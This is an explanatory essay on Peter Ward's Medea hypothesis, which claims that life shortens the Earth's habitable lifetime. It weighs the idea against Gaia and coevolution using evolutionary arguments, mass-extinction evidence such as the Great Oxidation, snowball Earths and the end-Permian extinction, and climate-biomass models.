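# The Medea hypothesis: Peter Ward's claim that life undermines its own survival

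## What does the Medea hypothesis claim, and does it follow from Darwinian evolution?

The Medea hypothesis is the claim that life as a whole shortens the time its planet stays habitable. Peter Ward, a paleontologist at the University of Washington who studies mass extinctions, proposed it in *The Medea Hypothesis* (2009). He named it after the sorceress of Greek myth who killed her own children, in reply to the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s. The Gaia hypothesis, named after the Greek goddess of the Earth, holds that life helps keep the Earth fit for life. "Habitable" can mean different things in this dispute, because a planet can support microbes long before and long after it can support plants and animals. Ward predicts a final decline that begins with the plants and ends with the death of the last microbe.

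### From the air of Mars to Gaia

In the 1960s Lovelock and Dian Hitchcock, working with NASA, asked whether they could use the atmosphere of Mars to work out if it had life. Martian air is mostly carbon dioxide, with a little nitrogen and almost no oxygen or methane. Its gases have more or less finished reacting with one another, a state that chemists call equilibrium. The Earth's air is far from equilibrium. It contains both oxygen and methane, which react together and would run down if living things didn't replace them. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) puts the oxygen level before life at about one part in a trillion; today it is about a fifth of the air. Lovelock and Hitchcock concluded that Mars was lifeless, a decade before the Viking landers arrived in 1976 and found no sign of life.

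*Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) presents the inference as a thought experiment. If we sealed a sample of the Earth's air in a container with some surface rock for 10,000 years, the composition of both would change a good deal. Martian air and rock would barely change under the same conditions.

All this shows that life alters the atmosphere. Lovelock went further and proposed that life controls it. In 1974 he and Margulis wrote of homeostasis "by and for the biosphere", using the physiological term for how a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. The Sun has brightened by about 30 per cent over 4.5 billion years, yet the Earth has kept its liquid water, which looked to Lovelock like regulation. Toby Tyrrell, an Earth system scientist at the University of Southampton, does not accept that life controls the atmosphere just because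 it influences it. In Boyle's summary of his case, life only has to affect its surroundings for the atmosphere to be out of equilibrium.

Ward distinguishes several versions of the Gaia hypothesis. In "optimising" Gaia, life keeps making the planet more hospitable. In "self-regulating" Gaia, life only keeps conditions such as temperature and oxygen within a range it can tolerate. In "coevolutionary" Gaia, life and the environment change together, each affecting the other, which Ward considers too weak a claim to dispute. In a "progressive, deterministic" version, a few early nutrient cycles fix the paths open to later life. Ward disputes the versions in which life regulates the planet. According to Harter (2009), in a guest *Book review*, he mainly sets out to refute a refinement by the Earth system scientist Tim Lenton, in which life gets better at regulating its planet over time. Ward chooses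 this version because it makes predictions he can check.

### Feedback and the weathering thermostat

Regulation depends on feedback, in which the response to a change affects the change itself. Negative feedback reduces the original change, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating down in a warm room. Positive feedback enlarges it, as when a cooling planet grows more ice, which reflects sunlight and cools the planet further. "Positive" and "negative" here do not mean good and bad. Kirchner (2003), in *The Gaia Hypothesis*, points out that organisms that improve their surroundings for themselves will multiply and so improve them further, which is positive feedback. The two central ideas of Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, that life stabilises its environment and that life improves it, therefore conflict.

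Over geological time, the Earth's most important thermostat is the weathering of silicate rocks such as granite. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Some of the gas dissolves in rain and forms a weak acid that attacks the rock. Rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea, where the carbon ends up in limestone. For a simple calcium silicate, the net reaction is CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂. The reaction runs faster when it is warm, so a warmer Earth removes carbon dioxide more quickly and cools. On a colder Earth, weathering slows, volcanic carbon dioxide builds up, and the planet warms. The temperature settles where weathering removes carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it.

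Weathering can regulate temperature without life, but plants speed it up because their roots break rock apart and let in water and carbon dioxide. Weathering then removes more carbon dioxide at any given temperature. Since volcanoes still supply carbon dioxide at the same rate, carbon dioxide and temperature must fall until removal matches supply again. Whether this helps life depends on when it happens. As the Sun brightens, the cooling protects life from overheating, but it also brings carbon dioxide closer to the level below which plants cannot photosynthesise. Ward bases his forecast of life's end on that second effect.

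### What Ward claims

According to Harter, Ward's thesis is that life's net effect, past and future, is "to reduce the longevity of the Earth as a habitable planet". The University of Washington (2022) quotes another passage from the book, which predicts "a shortening of the time that life will exist on our planet". Both passages compare the Earth's actual habitable lifetime with the lifetime it would have had with no life on it, or perhaps with life that did not alter the planet.

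Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for this one. The first is that life sometimes causes disasters, as Ward argues at length. This may be true even if life lengthens the planet's habitable lifetime on balance. The second is that life fails to regulate its planet, which could be true even if its net effect were close to nothing. Harter thinks that Ward shifts from the strong thesis to a weak one. In his reading, the book really defends the claim that the Earth's physical cycles are well behaved and that life adds instabilities which occasionally become catastrophic. Harter doubts the strong thesis because life stripped greenhouse gases from the early air, and without life the Earth might have overheated long ago.

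Ward backs the thesis with seven statements that he offers as testable:

- Populations grow past the number that their surroundings can support, so more individuals die than limited resources alone would dictate.
- Life poisons itself in closed systems.
- Species that share an ecosystem compete until some die out or leave.
- Life produces many feedbacks in the Earth's systems, and most of them are positive.
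- The number of species and the total amount of living matter, or biomass, can move independently.
- Biomass rises in steps as better metabolisms appear, and after each step it slowly decays to below the level that followed the new group's first diversification.
- Except where disturbance is low, ecosystems move towards fewer species as the strongest competitors take over.

Most of these are statements about ecology, and they could all be true on a planet that life keeps habitable for as long as its star allows. Bacteria in a sealed flask poison themselves, but the Earth receives fresh energy from the Sun, and one organism's waste is often another's food. Boyle notes that living things recycle the essential elements far more intensively than a lifeless planet would. The statement about biomass bears most directly on the thesis, and assessing it depends on models of the planet's past and future.

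The statement about feedbacks has some independent support. Kirchner cites an estimate by the climate scientist Daniel Lashof that biological feedbacks on present-day warming have a combined "gain" of 0.08 to 0.44. A gain of g, acting alone, multiplies an initial warming by 1/(1 − g), so these feedbacks would amplify warming by 9 to 79 per cent. Turney (2009), in a review of *The Medea Hypothesis*, also found Ward persuasive on this point, though not on his thesis as a whole. But Lashof's figures concern the warming that people are causing now, and the importance of a feedback depends on the timescale. Weathering, for example, hardly matters over a century but has an enormous effect over a million years. In an exchange with Kirchner, Lenton and the ecologist David Wilkinson argued that counting the positive and negative feedbacks does not give the sign of their total effect, and Kirchner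 agreed. A majority of positive feedbacks would therefore be consistent with Ward's picture but would not establish it.

### The argument from natural selection

Ward bases his case partly on the record of the past, but he also thinks self-destruction follows from what life is. Many biologists, and NASA, define life partly by its capacity for Darwinian evolution, and Ward writes that this capacity is the source of life's "inherent 'suicidalness'". If he is right, the conclusion applies to any planet with life.

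The argument is roughly that organisms produce more offspring than can survive, and those that turn resources into offspring fastest leave the most descendants. Natural selection therefore favors immediate reproduction over restraint, and populations grow until they exhaust their food or pollute their surroundings. When a new way of living spreads around the globe, its waste and its demands change the air and the oceans. Ward writes, in a passage that Turney quotes, that aggregates of species "have effects not selected for - lethal effects". He compares them to people, many of whom try to limit their impact on the planet while humanity as a whole transforms it.

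In a review of *The Medea Hypothesis*, Korthof (2009) accepts that competition follows from Darwin's premises but rejects the rest of the argument. A predator that exterminated its prey would starve, yet predators and prey both still exist. Korthof infers that a simple version of Darwinism might predict self-destruction, but that the true version must be less simple. He adds that Ward ignores how species create opportunities for others, as the microbes that first released oxygen did for animals.

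The objection works well for foxes and rabbits, but it is weaker against the cases Ward cares about most. A shortage of prey affects predators within a generation or so, and their numbers fall before the prey is gone. Damage to the climate, however, may arrive long after the organisms responsible have spread, and it affects all other organisms too.

That last feature, damage or benefit that everyone shares, is central to the standard Darwinian objection to Gaia. In 1981 the biologist Ford Doolittle asked why organisms that help to maintain the planet would leave more offspring than those that do not. Kirchner makes the objection with algebra. Suppose a trait gives its carriers a private advantage b and also changes the shared environment by an amount e, which can be positive or negative. Carriers gain b + e and non-carriers gain e. Selection depends on the difference, b, so the environmental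 effect cancels out whether it is good or bad. There are exceptions in patchy populations, where organisms that improve their surroundings mostly benefit others of their own kind, but Kirchner finds it difficult to see how these could work for something as well mixed as the atmosphere.

This reasoning undercuts Ward's deduction as much as it undercuts Gaia. If selection operates regardless of planetary effects, it gives no reason to expect those effects to be either good or bad. Lovelock and Andrew Watson built the Daisyworld model to defend Gaia. In it, black daisies warm the planet and white daisies cool it. Both prefer the same temperature, and together they hold the planet's temperature steady. As Boyle recounts, critics soon noticed that if the white daisies preferred the cold, they would cool the planet, spread, and cool it further. The same kind of selection can therefore stabilise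 the temperature or destabilise it, depending on which temperatures the modeller assumes the daisies prefer.

There is a reply open to Ward. Perhaps b and e are not independent. An organism that hoards a scarce nutrient gains by the very act that impoverishes its surroundings, and Kirchner describes how this can escalate: as the nutrient gets scarcer, efficient hoarders gain a larger advantage still. Tyrrell calls the result "biotic plunder". Plankton have stripped the nutrients from most of the surface ocean and left a near-desert over more than half the globe. This seems to me the best Darwinian case for a tilt towards harm. *But it is a tilt towards poverty, and the plunder stops when the plankton themselves begin to starve.*

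Kirchner generalises from this that a biological feedback cannot push conditions past the point where the organisms driving it die out. It can still make conditions lethal to other organisms, as happened to oxygen-intolerant microbes wherever air reached them. The limit protects life as a whole only if the damage stops when the organisms causing it die out. If a physical process such as spreading ice takes over, the change could continue without them. So Darwinian life can, in principle, destroy itself, but Ward claims that it tends to, and that does not follow from natural selection.

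Life has survived for some 3.5 billion years, which Korthof counts against Medea, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life has lasted long enough to produce them, however rare such planets are. Wilkinson (2015), in a review of Tyrrell's *On Gaia*, accepts this but still thinks that the Earth's feedbacks must have been at least partly stabilising, either by luck or because living planets tend to have stabilising feedbacks. He sees no easy way to tell which, with only one planet to study.

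### Could selection act on the planet's chemistry?

Doolittle has since become more sympathetic to the Gaia hypothesis. Microbes convert nutrients such as nitrogen from one chemical form to another in a cycle, which can continue even as the species that carry out each step are replaced. Doolittle sums this up as "it's the song, not the singer". Cycles do not reproduce, but some may last longer than others, and he suggests that this "persistence selection" could shape life on a planetary scale. If so, the algebra above would be incomplete.

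*Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) models how this might happen. An imaginary nutrient exists in three forms, and four species, A to D, convert one form into another. In each species, only some individuals perform the conversion. In the short loop, A turns form 1 into form 2 and B turns it back. In the long loop, C turns form 1 into form 3, D turns form 3 into form 2, and B turns form 2 back into form 1. The by-products of A and B also react with an isolated reservoir, similar to a frozen store of greenhouse gas. Once the whole reservoir has reacted, its contents escape, the climate shifts abruptly, and the new climate suppresses species C.

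The short loop then displaces the long one. Selection within the species never favours the short loop's genes over the long loop's; the climate determines which loop survives. In one pair of simulations, the takeover occurred when the climate process ran ten times slower than the biology, but not when it ran twenty times slower. From a separate model, Boyle and colleagues put the chance of the whole chain of events at roughly one in twenty, which they take to mean that it describes rare upheavals rather than everyday evolution. Their main historical example is the Great Oxidation, the first lasting rise of oxygen in the air about 2.4 billion years ago, when a cycle based on producing and breathing oxygen made most of the planet unliveable for its predecessors. Ward counts the same event among the worst harms life has done to itself.

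This result supports Gaia less than it first appears to. The winning loop in the model maintains conditions that suit itself, and its success lowers the average amount of the nutrient in the system. Boyle and colleagues also say that a gene can still win in the short run and later drive itself, or the rest of the biosphere, extinct. In his own review, Boyle asks whether, on average over the Earth's history, genes that promote habitability have left more descendants than genes that destroy it. He considers three responses: reject Gaia, explain regulation without natural selection, or widen the idea of selection to include cycles. He prefers the third, but admits that displacing a rival cycle has no clear connection to habitability for life as a whole.

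Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, are more sceptical. They accept that things that never reproduce can undergo selection by differential survival, provided they form a population whose members vary. But the Earth has only one biosphere. If it has become more stable, that is a change in a single thing, not selection among many, and nobody can tell whether it lasted because of its stabilising features or by chance. They conclude that the traditional Darwinian critique of Gaia "was basically correct". The same reasoning rules out an evolved tendency for life to destroy itself.

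### Coevolution, the third position

Kirchner and Tyrrell both reject Gaia without adopting anything like Medea. Kirchner's evidence includes the weak response of living things to carbon dioxide emitted by people: by 2003 its concentration in the air had risen about 35 per cent, but the land biosphere had adjusted its gross uptake or release by only about 2 per cent. Tyrrell gave three reasons in a University of Southampton statement, *New book finds Gaia Hypothesis implausible* (2013): no fact requires Gaia to explain it, no accepted mechanism would produce it, and the main arguments for it are either mistaken or support its rivals equally well. He prefers coevolution, an idea he credits to Stephen Schneider and Randi Londer, in which life and environment shape each other with no built-in tendency towards improvement or harm. Wilkinson objects that coevolution was part of Gaia from the start,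 and that Lovelock deserves credit for spreading the idea.

Evidence that life has failed to regulate the Earth, or has sometimes badly damaged it, counts against the Gaia hypothesis. But it isn't enough to establish Medea, because a coevolutionist also expects harmful episodes along with beneficial ones. To support Medea, Ward has to show that the harm outweighs the benefit over the planet's lifetime.

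Well-known scientists endorsed the book in comments printed with it, including the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, the ecologist Simon Levin, the geobiologist Joseph Kirschvink, the Earth scientist Lee Kump and the NASA astrobiologist Chris McKay. Levin called it "very convincing", and Kirschvink expected thirty years of debate. David Schwartzman, who has studied how life speeds up weathering, praised its critique of the optimising and self-regulating versions of Gaia and its examples of positive feedback. A coevolutionist could also praise both.

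## Did life cause the catastrophes that Ward blames on it?

Ward's evidence from the past is a list of "Medean events", large drops in the diversity or amount of life that he attributes to life itself. The table uses Ward's dates, most of which come from Harter's account of the book. The last two columns grade whether each event happened and whether life caused it. Two entries involve euxinic water, which contains no oxygen and is rich in hydrogen sulphide, a poison that certain bacteria make.

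| Event | Ward's date (years ago) | Did it happen? | Did life cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane haze | 3.7 billion | Speculative | Microbes could have made the methane |
| Great Oxidation | 2.5 billion | Rise of oxygen certain; mass death only inferred | Yes: microbes made the oxygen |
| First snowball Earth | 2.3 billion | Well supported | Probably, in part |
| Euxinic oceans | 2 to 1 billion | In some waters; extent disputed | Bacteria made the sulphide; harm uncertain |
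| Second snowball Earth | 700 million | Well established | Possible; mechanism disputed |
| Decline of microbial mats | 600 million | Well established | Plausible: animals ate them |
| Ice age after the first forests | 400 million | Well established | Widely accepted as a major cause |
| Extinctions in euxinic seas | 490, 360, 251, 201, 190 and 100 million | Extinctions well established; role of sulphide varies | Bacteria made the sulphide; volcanoes started at least two |

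The methane haze is the weakest of Ward's examples. Ward thinks that microbes released so much methane that a smog nearly blotted out the Sun and almost ended life soon after it began. Donoghue and colleagues accept that microbes kept the air rich in methane about a billion years later, but methane-rich air is not evidence of a die-off. Harter could not see why the book counts the haze as Medean, since its cooling offset volcanic heat.

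The decline of the mats is much better documented. Animals ate them, and Ward adds that animal droppings sank to the sea floor and took organic matter out of circulation. But Ward claims that the total amount of life fell, and we cannot measure that from fossil mats.

### The Great Oxidation

The rise of oxygen is beyond serious doubt. Rocks older than about 2.4 billion years contain river-borne grains of pyrite and uraninite, which oxygen destroys, and a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only in air with almost no oxygen. Both disappear in younger rocks, and rust-red sediments appear on land. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* puts the earlier oxygen level at about a hundred-thousandth of today's or less. The new oxygen came from cyanobacteria, microbes that take hydrogen from water for photosynthesis and release the oxygen as waste.

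Ward calls the result the first and perhaps the most extreme mass extinction, because oxygen was poisonous to most microbes then alive. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, agree that mass death is a reasonable inference but call the evidence for it "scant". Microbes leave few fossils, and even fewer that researchers can assign to a species. Korthof, in his review of Ward, also asked for proof of how much had died.

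A modern spring provides some indirect evidence. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* finds a far more diverse community in the spring's oxygen-free, sulphur-rich parts than in the water exposed to oxygen, and argues that oxygen reduced many ancient lineages in the same way. The comparison also shows that some of those lineages have survived in refuges to this day.

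The best measurement of a biological collapse from this period comes from the end of the Great Oxidation, some 300 million years after oxygen first rose. Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019), in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, studied crystals of barite, a sulphate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in subarctic Canada. When pyrite weathers, the sulphate it forms takes in a little oxygen from the air. Ozone chemistry high in the atmosphere leaves that oxygen short of the isotope oxygen-17, while photosynthesis adds oxygen without the shortage. Once oxygen and carbon dioxide levels are accounted for, a large shortage in old sulphate therefore points to weak photosynthesis.

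Sulphates from the Great Oxidation have an average oxygen-17 shortage of 0.18 parts per thousand. In the Canadian crystals, whose sulphate is about 2.02 billion years old, the shortage is between 0.55 and 0.78 parts per thousand. Hodgskiss and colleagues calculated for a range of possible atmospheres that photosynthetic production must have fallen by more than 80 per cent, even if the oxygen level stayed the same. They think a tenfold fall is more likely, from about 60 per cent of the modern rate to 6 per cent.

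This would exceed the fall in production at any later mass extinction, but it does not support Ward's account of a poisoning. Hodgskiss and colleagues suspect that a shortage of nutrients, most likely phosphorus, caused it. They describe the preceding period as a "feast", which would mean that the biosphere was highly productive while oxygen was at its height.

### How oxygen could have frozen the planet

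Ward usually explains the first snowball Earth by saying that photosynthetic microbes took so much carbon dioxide out of the air that the oceans froze. But decay returns the carbon to the air unless sediment buries the dead organisms first, and a gradual loss of carbon dioxide would give the weathering thermostat time to respond.

Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues (2005) proposed a faster mechanism in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth*. They suppose that methane from microbes kept the Earth warm when the Sun was young and dimmer. Oxygen converts methane into carbon dioxide, which traps less heat. Harter's summary of the book mentions the loss of both methane and carbon dioxide, so Ward may accept this mechanism too.

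Whether the loss of methane could freeze the planet depends on how fast it happened, because the weathering thermostat takes about a million years to respond. Kopp and colleagues modelled an ocean in which phosphorus and nitrogen limit the growth of cyanobacteria and dissolved iron removes the oxygen they release. Oxygen begins to escape once the supply of phosphorus exceeds about one-fiftieth of the supply of iron. It could then destroy the methane within a few million years, and perhaps within one million. The planet might freeze before enough carbon dioxide had built up to prevent it.

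Rocks in South Africa fit parts of this story. Glacial deposits there interlock with lavas that erupted about 11 degrees from the equator, so the ice reached the tropics. Above them is a bed of manganese ore some 50 metres thick, which could hardly have formed without free oxygen. Kopp and colleagues attribute the ore to a bloom of cyanobacteria after the thaw, which fed on nutrients that had built up under the ice.

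Later work has undermined the chronology of Kopp and colleagues more than their mechanism. They argued that cyanobacteria evolved shortly before the freeze, but allowed that cyanobacteria might be older if nutrients had been too scarce for their oxygen to escape. Horne, Goldblatt and Kump (2025), in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation*, state that oxygenic photosynthesis existed by 2.5 billion years ago at the latest and possibly by 3.5 billion. If cyanobacteria are that much older, they did not cause the disaster by themselves, and may have lived harmlessly for hundreds of millions of years until the planet's chemistry changed.

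The order of events is also uncertain. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* reports that recent evidence suggests oxygen rose before the glaciations, as the methane explanation requires. Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, still call the precise relationship between the two unclear. In their model, the hot, carbon-rich climate after a thaw drives a further large rise in oxygen over one to ten million years, so the ice ages may have helped cause part of the oxidation. Geology also contributed. *Extreme sensitivity in Snowball Earth formation to mountains on PaleoProterozoic supercontinents* cites the weathering of fresh basalt during the breakup of a supercontinent, when the Sun was about 19 per cent weaker than it is today.

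Ward blames the first multicellular plants for the second snowball Earth, between 720 and 635 million years ago. Algeo and Shen link the cold to the burial of organic carbon, but they report two different explanations for it. One is that early animals increased the burial, and the other is that weathering supplied more phosphorus to marine life. In *The Snowball Earth*, Hoffman and Schrag (1999) argued that these climate shocks triggered the evolution of animals.

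### Plants, rock and ice

Ward has better evidence for his claim that plants cooled the planet. Plants break up rock with their roots and return moisture to the air, and the wetter climate speeds up weathering further. *A Paleozoic oxygenation event driven by the first land plants* (Lenton, Mills and Daines, 2015) describes as widely accepted the view that rooted plants and the first forests sped up weathering and cooled the Earth into a long series of glaciations. Ward has variously put the length of this ice age at 50 and 90 million years.

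Plants may have done something similar before they had roots. Lenton, Crouch and colleagues (2012), in *First plants cooled the Ordovician*, grew a modern moss on crushed granite and andesite. The moss secretes acids, and rock covered with it released about 1.4 to 3.6 times as much calcium and 1.5 to 5.4 times as much magnesium as bare rock. When they added this kind of faster weathering to a model of the global carbon cycle, the model planet cooled by about 5 °C, as R&D World reported. The moss also released phosphorus and iron, which would have fed marine life and led to more carbon burial, cooling the planet by another 2 to 3 °C. That could have been enough to start the ice sheets of the Late Ordovician, about 444 million years ago.

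Results from a container of moss may not hold for a whole planet. The experiment used one living species in modern air, and the model did not account for how moss cover would have varied with climate. A later group, which included Lenton, instead simulated how much lichen and moss could have grown in the Ordovician and calculated the resulting weathering. They also found a large potential effect, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Weathering of rocks by lichens and mosses explains climate effects during Ordovician*. Two methods now support the cooling, though both rely on models.

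Algeo and Shen go further and blame plants for two of the five largest extinctions since animals appeared, those of the Late Ovdovician and the Late Devonian. They argue that nutrients washed from the land fed huge algal blooms, whose decay used up the oxygen in the water, and that carbon burial cooled the climate. Carbon isotopes from both periods point to burial, whereas isotopes from the extinctions that followed eruptions or impacts point to a release of carbon.

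Critics object that plants spread over tens of millions of years, while the main Devonian crises lasted between 50,000 and a few hundred thousand years. Algeo and Shen answer that species often spread in sudden jumps, as humans did when they reached new continents. But they admit that nobody has found a key new plant that appeared just before one of these crises, and Algeo has a stake in the idea because he helped propose it in 1995. The Late Ordovician extinction is missing from the dates that Harter reports, even though it is one of the best candidates for a Medean event.

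### The end-Permian extinction

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, killed about 90 per cent of marine species. Scientific American's *Paleontologist Peter Ward's "Medea hypothesis"* reported a lecture in which Ward gave his explanation. Volcanic carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the poles warm more than the tropics. This narrows the temperature difference that helps drive ocean circulation, so the water stops mixing and only the surface keeps its oxygen. Hydrogen sulphide-producing bacteria multiply below, and the gas eventually escapes into the air, where it poisons animals and plants and destroys the ozone layer.

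The early steps have strong support. Enormous eruptions in Siberia coincided with the extinction, and *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* estimates that they raised carbon dioxide to up to 4,000 parts per million, about ten times today's level. Bagherpour, Ardakani and colleagues (2026), in *Habitability at the edge of the redox boundary*, cite evidence that tropical seas in what is now China warmed from 21 to 36 °C. Wignall and Bond (2023), in *The great catastrophe*, describe an ocean model in which the added carbon dioxide warms the water and weakens its circulation. The model's oxygen loss is worst at high northern latitudes, which matches the rock record.

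Hydrogen sulphide was also present, and it reached sunlit water, as shown by chemical traces of green sulphur bacteria, which need both sulphide and light. At Meishan in China, the best-studied site, these traces are common in the rock layers leading up to each of two extinction pulses, about 55,000 years apart. But Wignall and Bond also report that euxinic water did not spread widely enough to strip the ocean of metals such as molybdenum until after the first pulse. On land, vegetation had collapsed tens to hundreds of thousands of years before the marine extinctions began. If that timing is right, gas from a euxinic ocean is unlikely to have started the collapse on land.

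Recent studies mostly treat sulphide as one cause of the deaths, alongside heat and lack of oxygen. Benton (2018), in *Hyperthermal-driven mass extinctions*, attributes deaths on the sea floor to oxygen loss and sulphide, deaths among plankton to heat, and deaths on land to heat, drought and acid rain. Wignall and Bond give most weight to oxygen loss on the sea floor and treat warming as a contributor. They cannot determine how much temperatures had risen by the first extinction pulse, because isotopes from the teeth of conodonts (small eel-like animals) suggest only a few degrees, while isotopes from the shells of ostracods (small crustaceans) suggest 10 °C.

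The pattern of survival also suggests that marine animals died from a lack of oxygen. Song, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Respiratory protein-driven selectivity during the Permian-Triassic mass extinction*, compared marine animals by how they carry oxygen round the body. Groups that relied on diffusion, or on the inefficient protein hemerythrin, suffered much heavier losses than groups with haemoglobin or haemocyanin. A lack of oxygen would be enough to explain this pattern, but the pattern does not rule out hydrogen sulphide, which also interferes with respiration.

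### Who started it?

Algeo and Shen distinguish the trigger of an extinction from the mechanism that kills. If a patient dies because an infection congested the lungs, the infection is the trigger and the congestion is the mechanism. By this standard, an impact triggered the end-Cretaceous extinction, and eruptions triggered the end-Permian and end-Triassic ones. Life triggered only the Late Ordovician and Late Devonian extinctions, if the plant hypothesis is right.

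Ward tends to blur this distinction. The University of Washington reported his view that only one of 15 mass extinctions came from an impact and that the rest resulted from the Earth's "own processes", which include volcanoes. In 2022 he told an interviewer that "Every one of the mass extinctions, it's life that kills itself off." Yet in his account of the end-Permian extinction, volcanoes supply the carbon dioxide.

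Life still contributed to the catastrophes. Oxygen disappears from stagnant water because microbes consume it, and the first carbon released in Siberia probably came from sediments that the magma baked. Algeo and Shen suggest that life spent billions of years burying carbon that eruptions and impacts could later release. They also think that scientists underrate biological triggers, and that nearly every major milestone in evolution probably led to a mass extinction. Ward has more support on that point now than he had in 2009. He still lacks an estimate of how bad the eruptions would have been without life's contribution, though the heat, at least, did not depend on bacteria.

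### Losses and gains

Even where life triggered a catastrophe, the changes that caused the losses also brought gains. Oxygen made animals possible, and the ozone layer formed from it. According to Algeo and Shen, complex cells appeared around the time of the Great Oxidation, and animals during a later rise in oxygen. Land plants may have caused two marine extinctions, but Hodgskiss and colleagues cite an estimate that their spread more than doubled the productivity of the biosphere.

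Ward has heard people, including scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence, argue that mass extinctions are good for diversity in the long run. He replied that after the Permian, life took 2 million years to return to anything close to what had been there before. This is a fair reason not to call extinctions harmless, but life did recover, and 2 million years is less than a thousandth of the time that life has existed. The end-Permian extinction did not obviously shorten the planet's habitable lifetime for either microbes or animals.

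### If life had no tendency either way

Even if life had no overall tendency to help or harm itself, it could still cause catastrophes. Species are adapted to the conditions they live in, so a large change in either direction will kill many of them. If five evolutionary innovations each warmed the planet by 5 °C and five others each cooled it by 5 °C, their net effect on temperature would be zero, but all ten could cause extinctions. A geologist could then count ten Medean events even though life had done nothing to shorten its future.

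The evidence is also biased toward disasters. Nineteenth-century geologists came to define most of the boundaries between eras and periods by extinctions, so disasters stand out in the geological record. If plants once removed carbon dioxide quickly enough to stop an eruption from becoming a catastrophe, no boundary would mark it, and Ward's list omits such cases. Harter interprets the catastrophes on Ward's list as cycles of bloom and bust, in which life fails to preserve existing conditions but has so far always had enough evolutionary potential to recover.

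Volcanoes, not life, ended the first snowball Earth. Their carbon dioxide built up above the ice for at least 35 million years, by the estimate that Kopp and colleagues use. Ward could cite this as support for his view that the planet is stable and life repeatedly destabilizes it. But one or two such recoveries cannot show that life has destabilized the climate more than it has steadied it.

A lasting loss would be better evidence for Medea than a catastrophe followed by recovery. The strongest candidate is the famine that Hodgskiss and colleagues infer after the Great Oxidation, when production stayed very low for about a billion years. If organisms caused it by locking away phosphorus, it would be a far larger Medean event than any later extinction. But one proposed explanation is that easily weathered rocks ran out, and production eventually rose above their most likely estimate for the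 feast before the famine.

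## Is life shortening Earth's habitable future?

Testing Ward's thesis requires a comparison with a lifeless Earth, which nobody can observe, so Ward and his critics both rely on models. Ward uses these models to argue that the total amount of living matter peaked long ago and that life is helping to use up the carbon dioxide plants need.

### Has the amount of life already peaked?

If life kept improving its planet, biomass should rise over time or at least hold steady. Ward expects it to have peaked and begun a long decline. Fossils cannot show the planet's total biomass, so he takes his curve from a model in *Causes and timing of future biosphere extinctions* (Franck, Bounama and von Bloh, 2006). A 2009 blog post with the same title describes the paper as more or less the cornerstone of Ward's book.

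The model follows carbon as it moves between the mantle, the ocean floor, the continental crust, the combined ocean and atmosphere, buried organic matter and living things. It includes the weathering thermostat and the sinking of the sea floor, which carries some limestone back into the mantle. Over time, the Sun brightens, the continents grow and the sea floor spreads more slowly. The model divides living things into three pools: prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus), simple eukaryotes (single cells with a nucleus) and complex multicellular life.

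Each pool's productivity is a maximum rate multiplied by two fractions, one for temperature and one for carbon dioxide. The temperature fraction is highest in the middle of the range the pool tolerates and zero at either end. In the first version of the model, prokaryotes tolerate average global temperatures of 2 to 100 °C, eukaryotes 5 to 45 °C and complex life 0 to 30 °C. The carbon dioxide fraction is (p − 10)/(p − 10 + 210.8), where p is roughly the concentration in parts per million (ppm). It is about 0.56 at the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm, about 0.40 at 150 ppm and zero at 10 ppm. Biomass settles at productivity multiplied by 12.5 years, the average time carbon spends in living things.

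Complex life appears in the model 542 million years ago, because Franck and colleagues adjusted its effect on weathering until it did. Biomass then jumps, carbon dioxide falls and the planet cools. After that, all three pools of biomass shrink. Complex life dies out 0.8 to 1.2 billion years from now, eukaryotes in 1.3 to 1.5 billion, and prokaryotes in about 1.6 billion.

The decline matches Ward's expectation, but only part of it has the cause he proposes. Complex life declines because carbon dioxide declines. The two simpler pools decline because the planet is now too cool for them. The model's prokaryotes, for example, do best near 51 °C, the middle of their range, which is far hotter than Earth is today. The decline of these pools is therefore weak evidence on whether life harms itself. Ward also forecasts that plants will starve first, whereas in the model heat kills complex life and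 then the eukaryotes, and only the prokaryotes starve.

Lenton, whose version of the Gaia hypothesis Ward set out to refute, refereed the paper. In *Interactive comment on “Causes and timing of future biosphere extinction”*, Lenton (2005) objected that 30 °C was too low a limit for complex life, which had flourished in past climates about that warm. He added that the model left out the cool poles, where life could retreat, and gave all three pools the same response to carbon dioxide. Replying to Lenton, Franck (2006) added a second version with upper limits of 45 °C for complex life and 60 °C for eukaryotes, which accounts for the later dates in the ranges above. An anonymous referee, in another *Interactive comment* (2005), asked whether the uncertainty in "1.6 billion years" was 0.3 billion years or 1.6 billion. Franck gave no error bars in reply, saying that testing more than ten parameters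 together would take enormous computing power, and accepted that the model leaves out evolution, so its organisms can never adapt.

The blogger also complained that Ward's book gives four dates for the peak in biomass: the Precambrian, the Cambrian, the Devonian to Carboniferous, and the Eocene. The model rules out the last two, because its biomass falls continuously after the Cambrian explosion and dips a little further when vascular plants, which have roots and internal vessels, spread about 350 million years ago. The blogger argued that Ward's early methane haze should have shown up in the model's temperatures, but this objection fails because the model omits hazes, clouds and the reflection of sunlight by ice. These omissions also mean that the model produces no snowball Earths, so Ward's biomass curve doesn't reflect the effects of those catastrophes on his list.

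Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, put the peak much later, finding that the biosphere is reaching its turning point about now. Land plants are also estimated to have more than doubled global productivity, which conflicts with a curve that dips when they spread. Even a real decline would not settle the dispute, because a brightening Sun could reduce biomass on a planet where life was prolonging its own survival.

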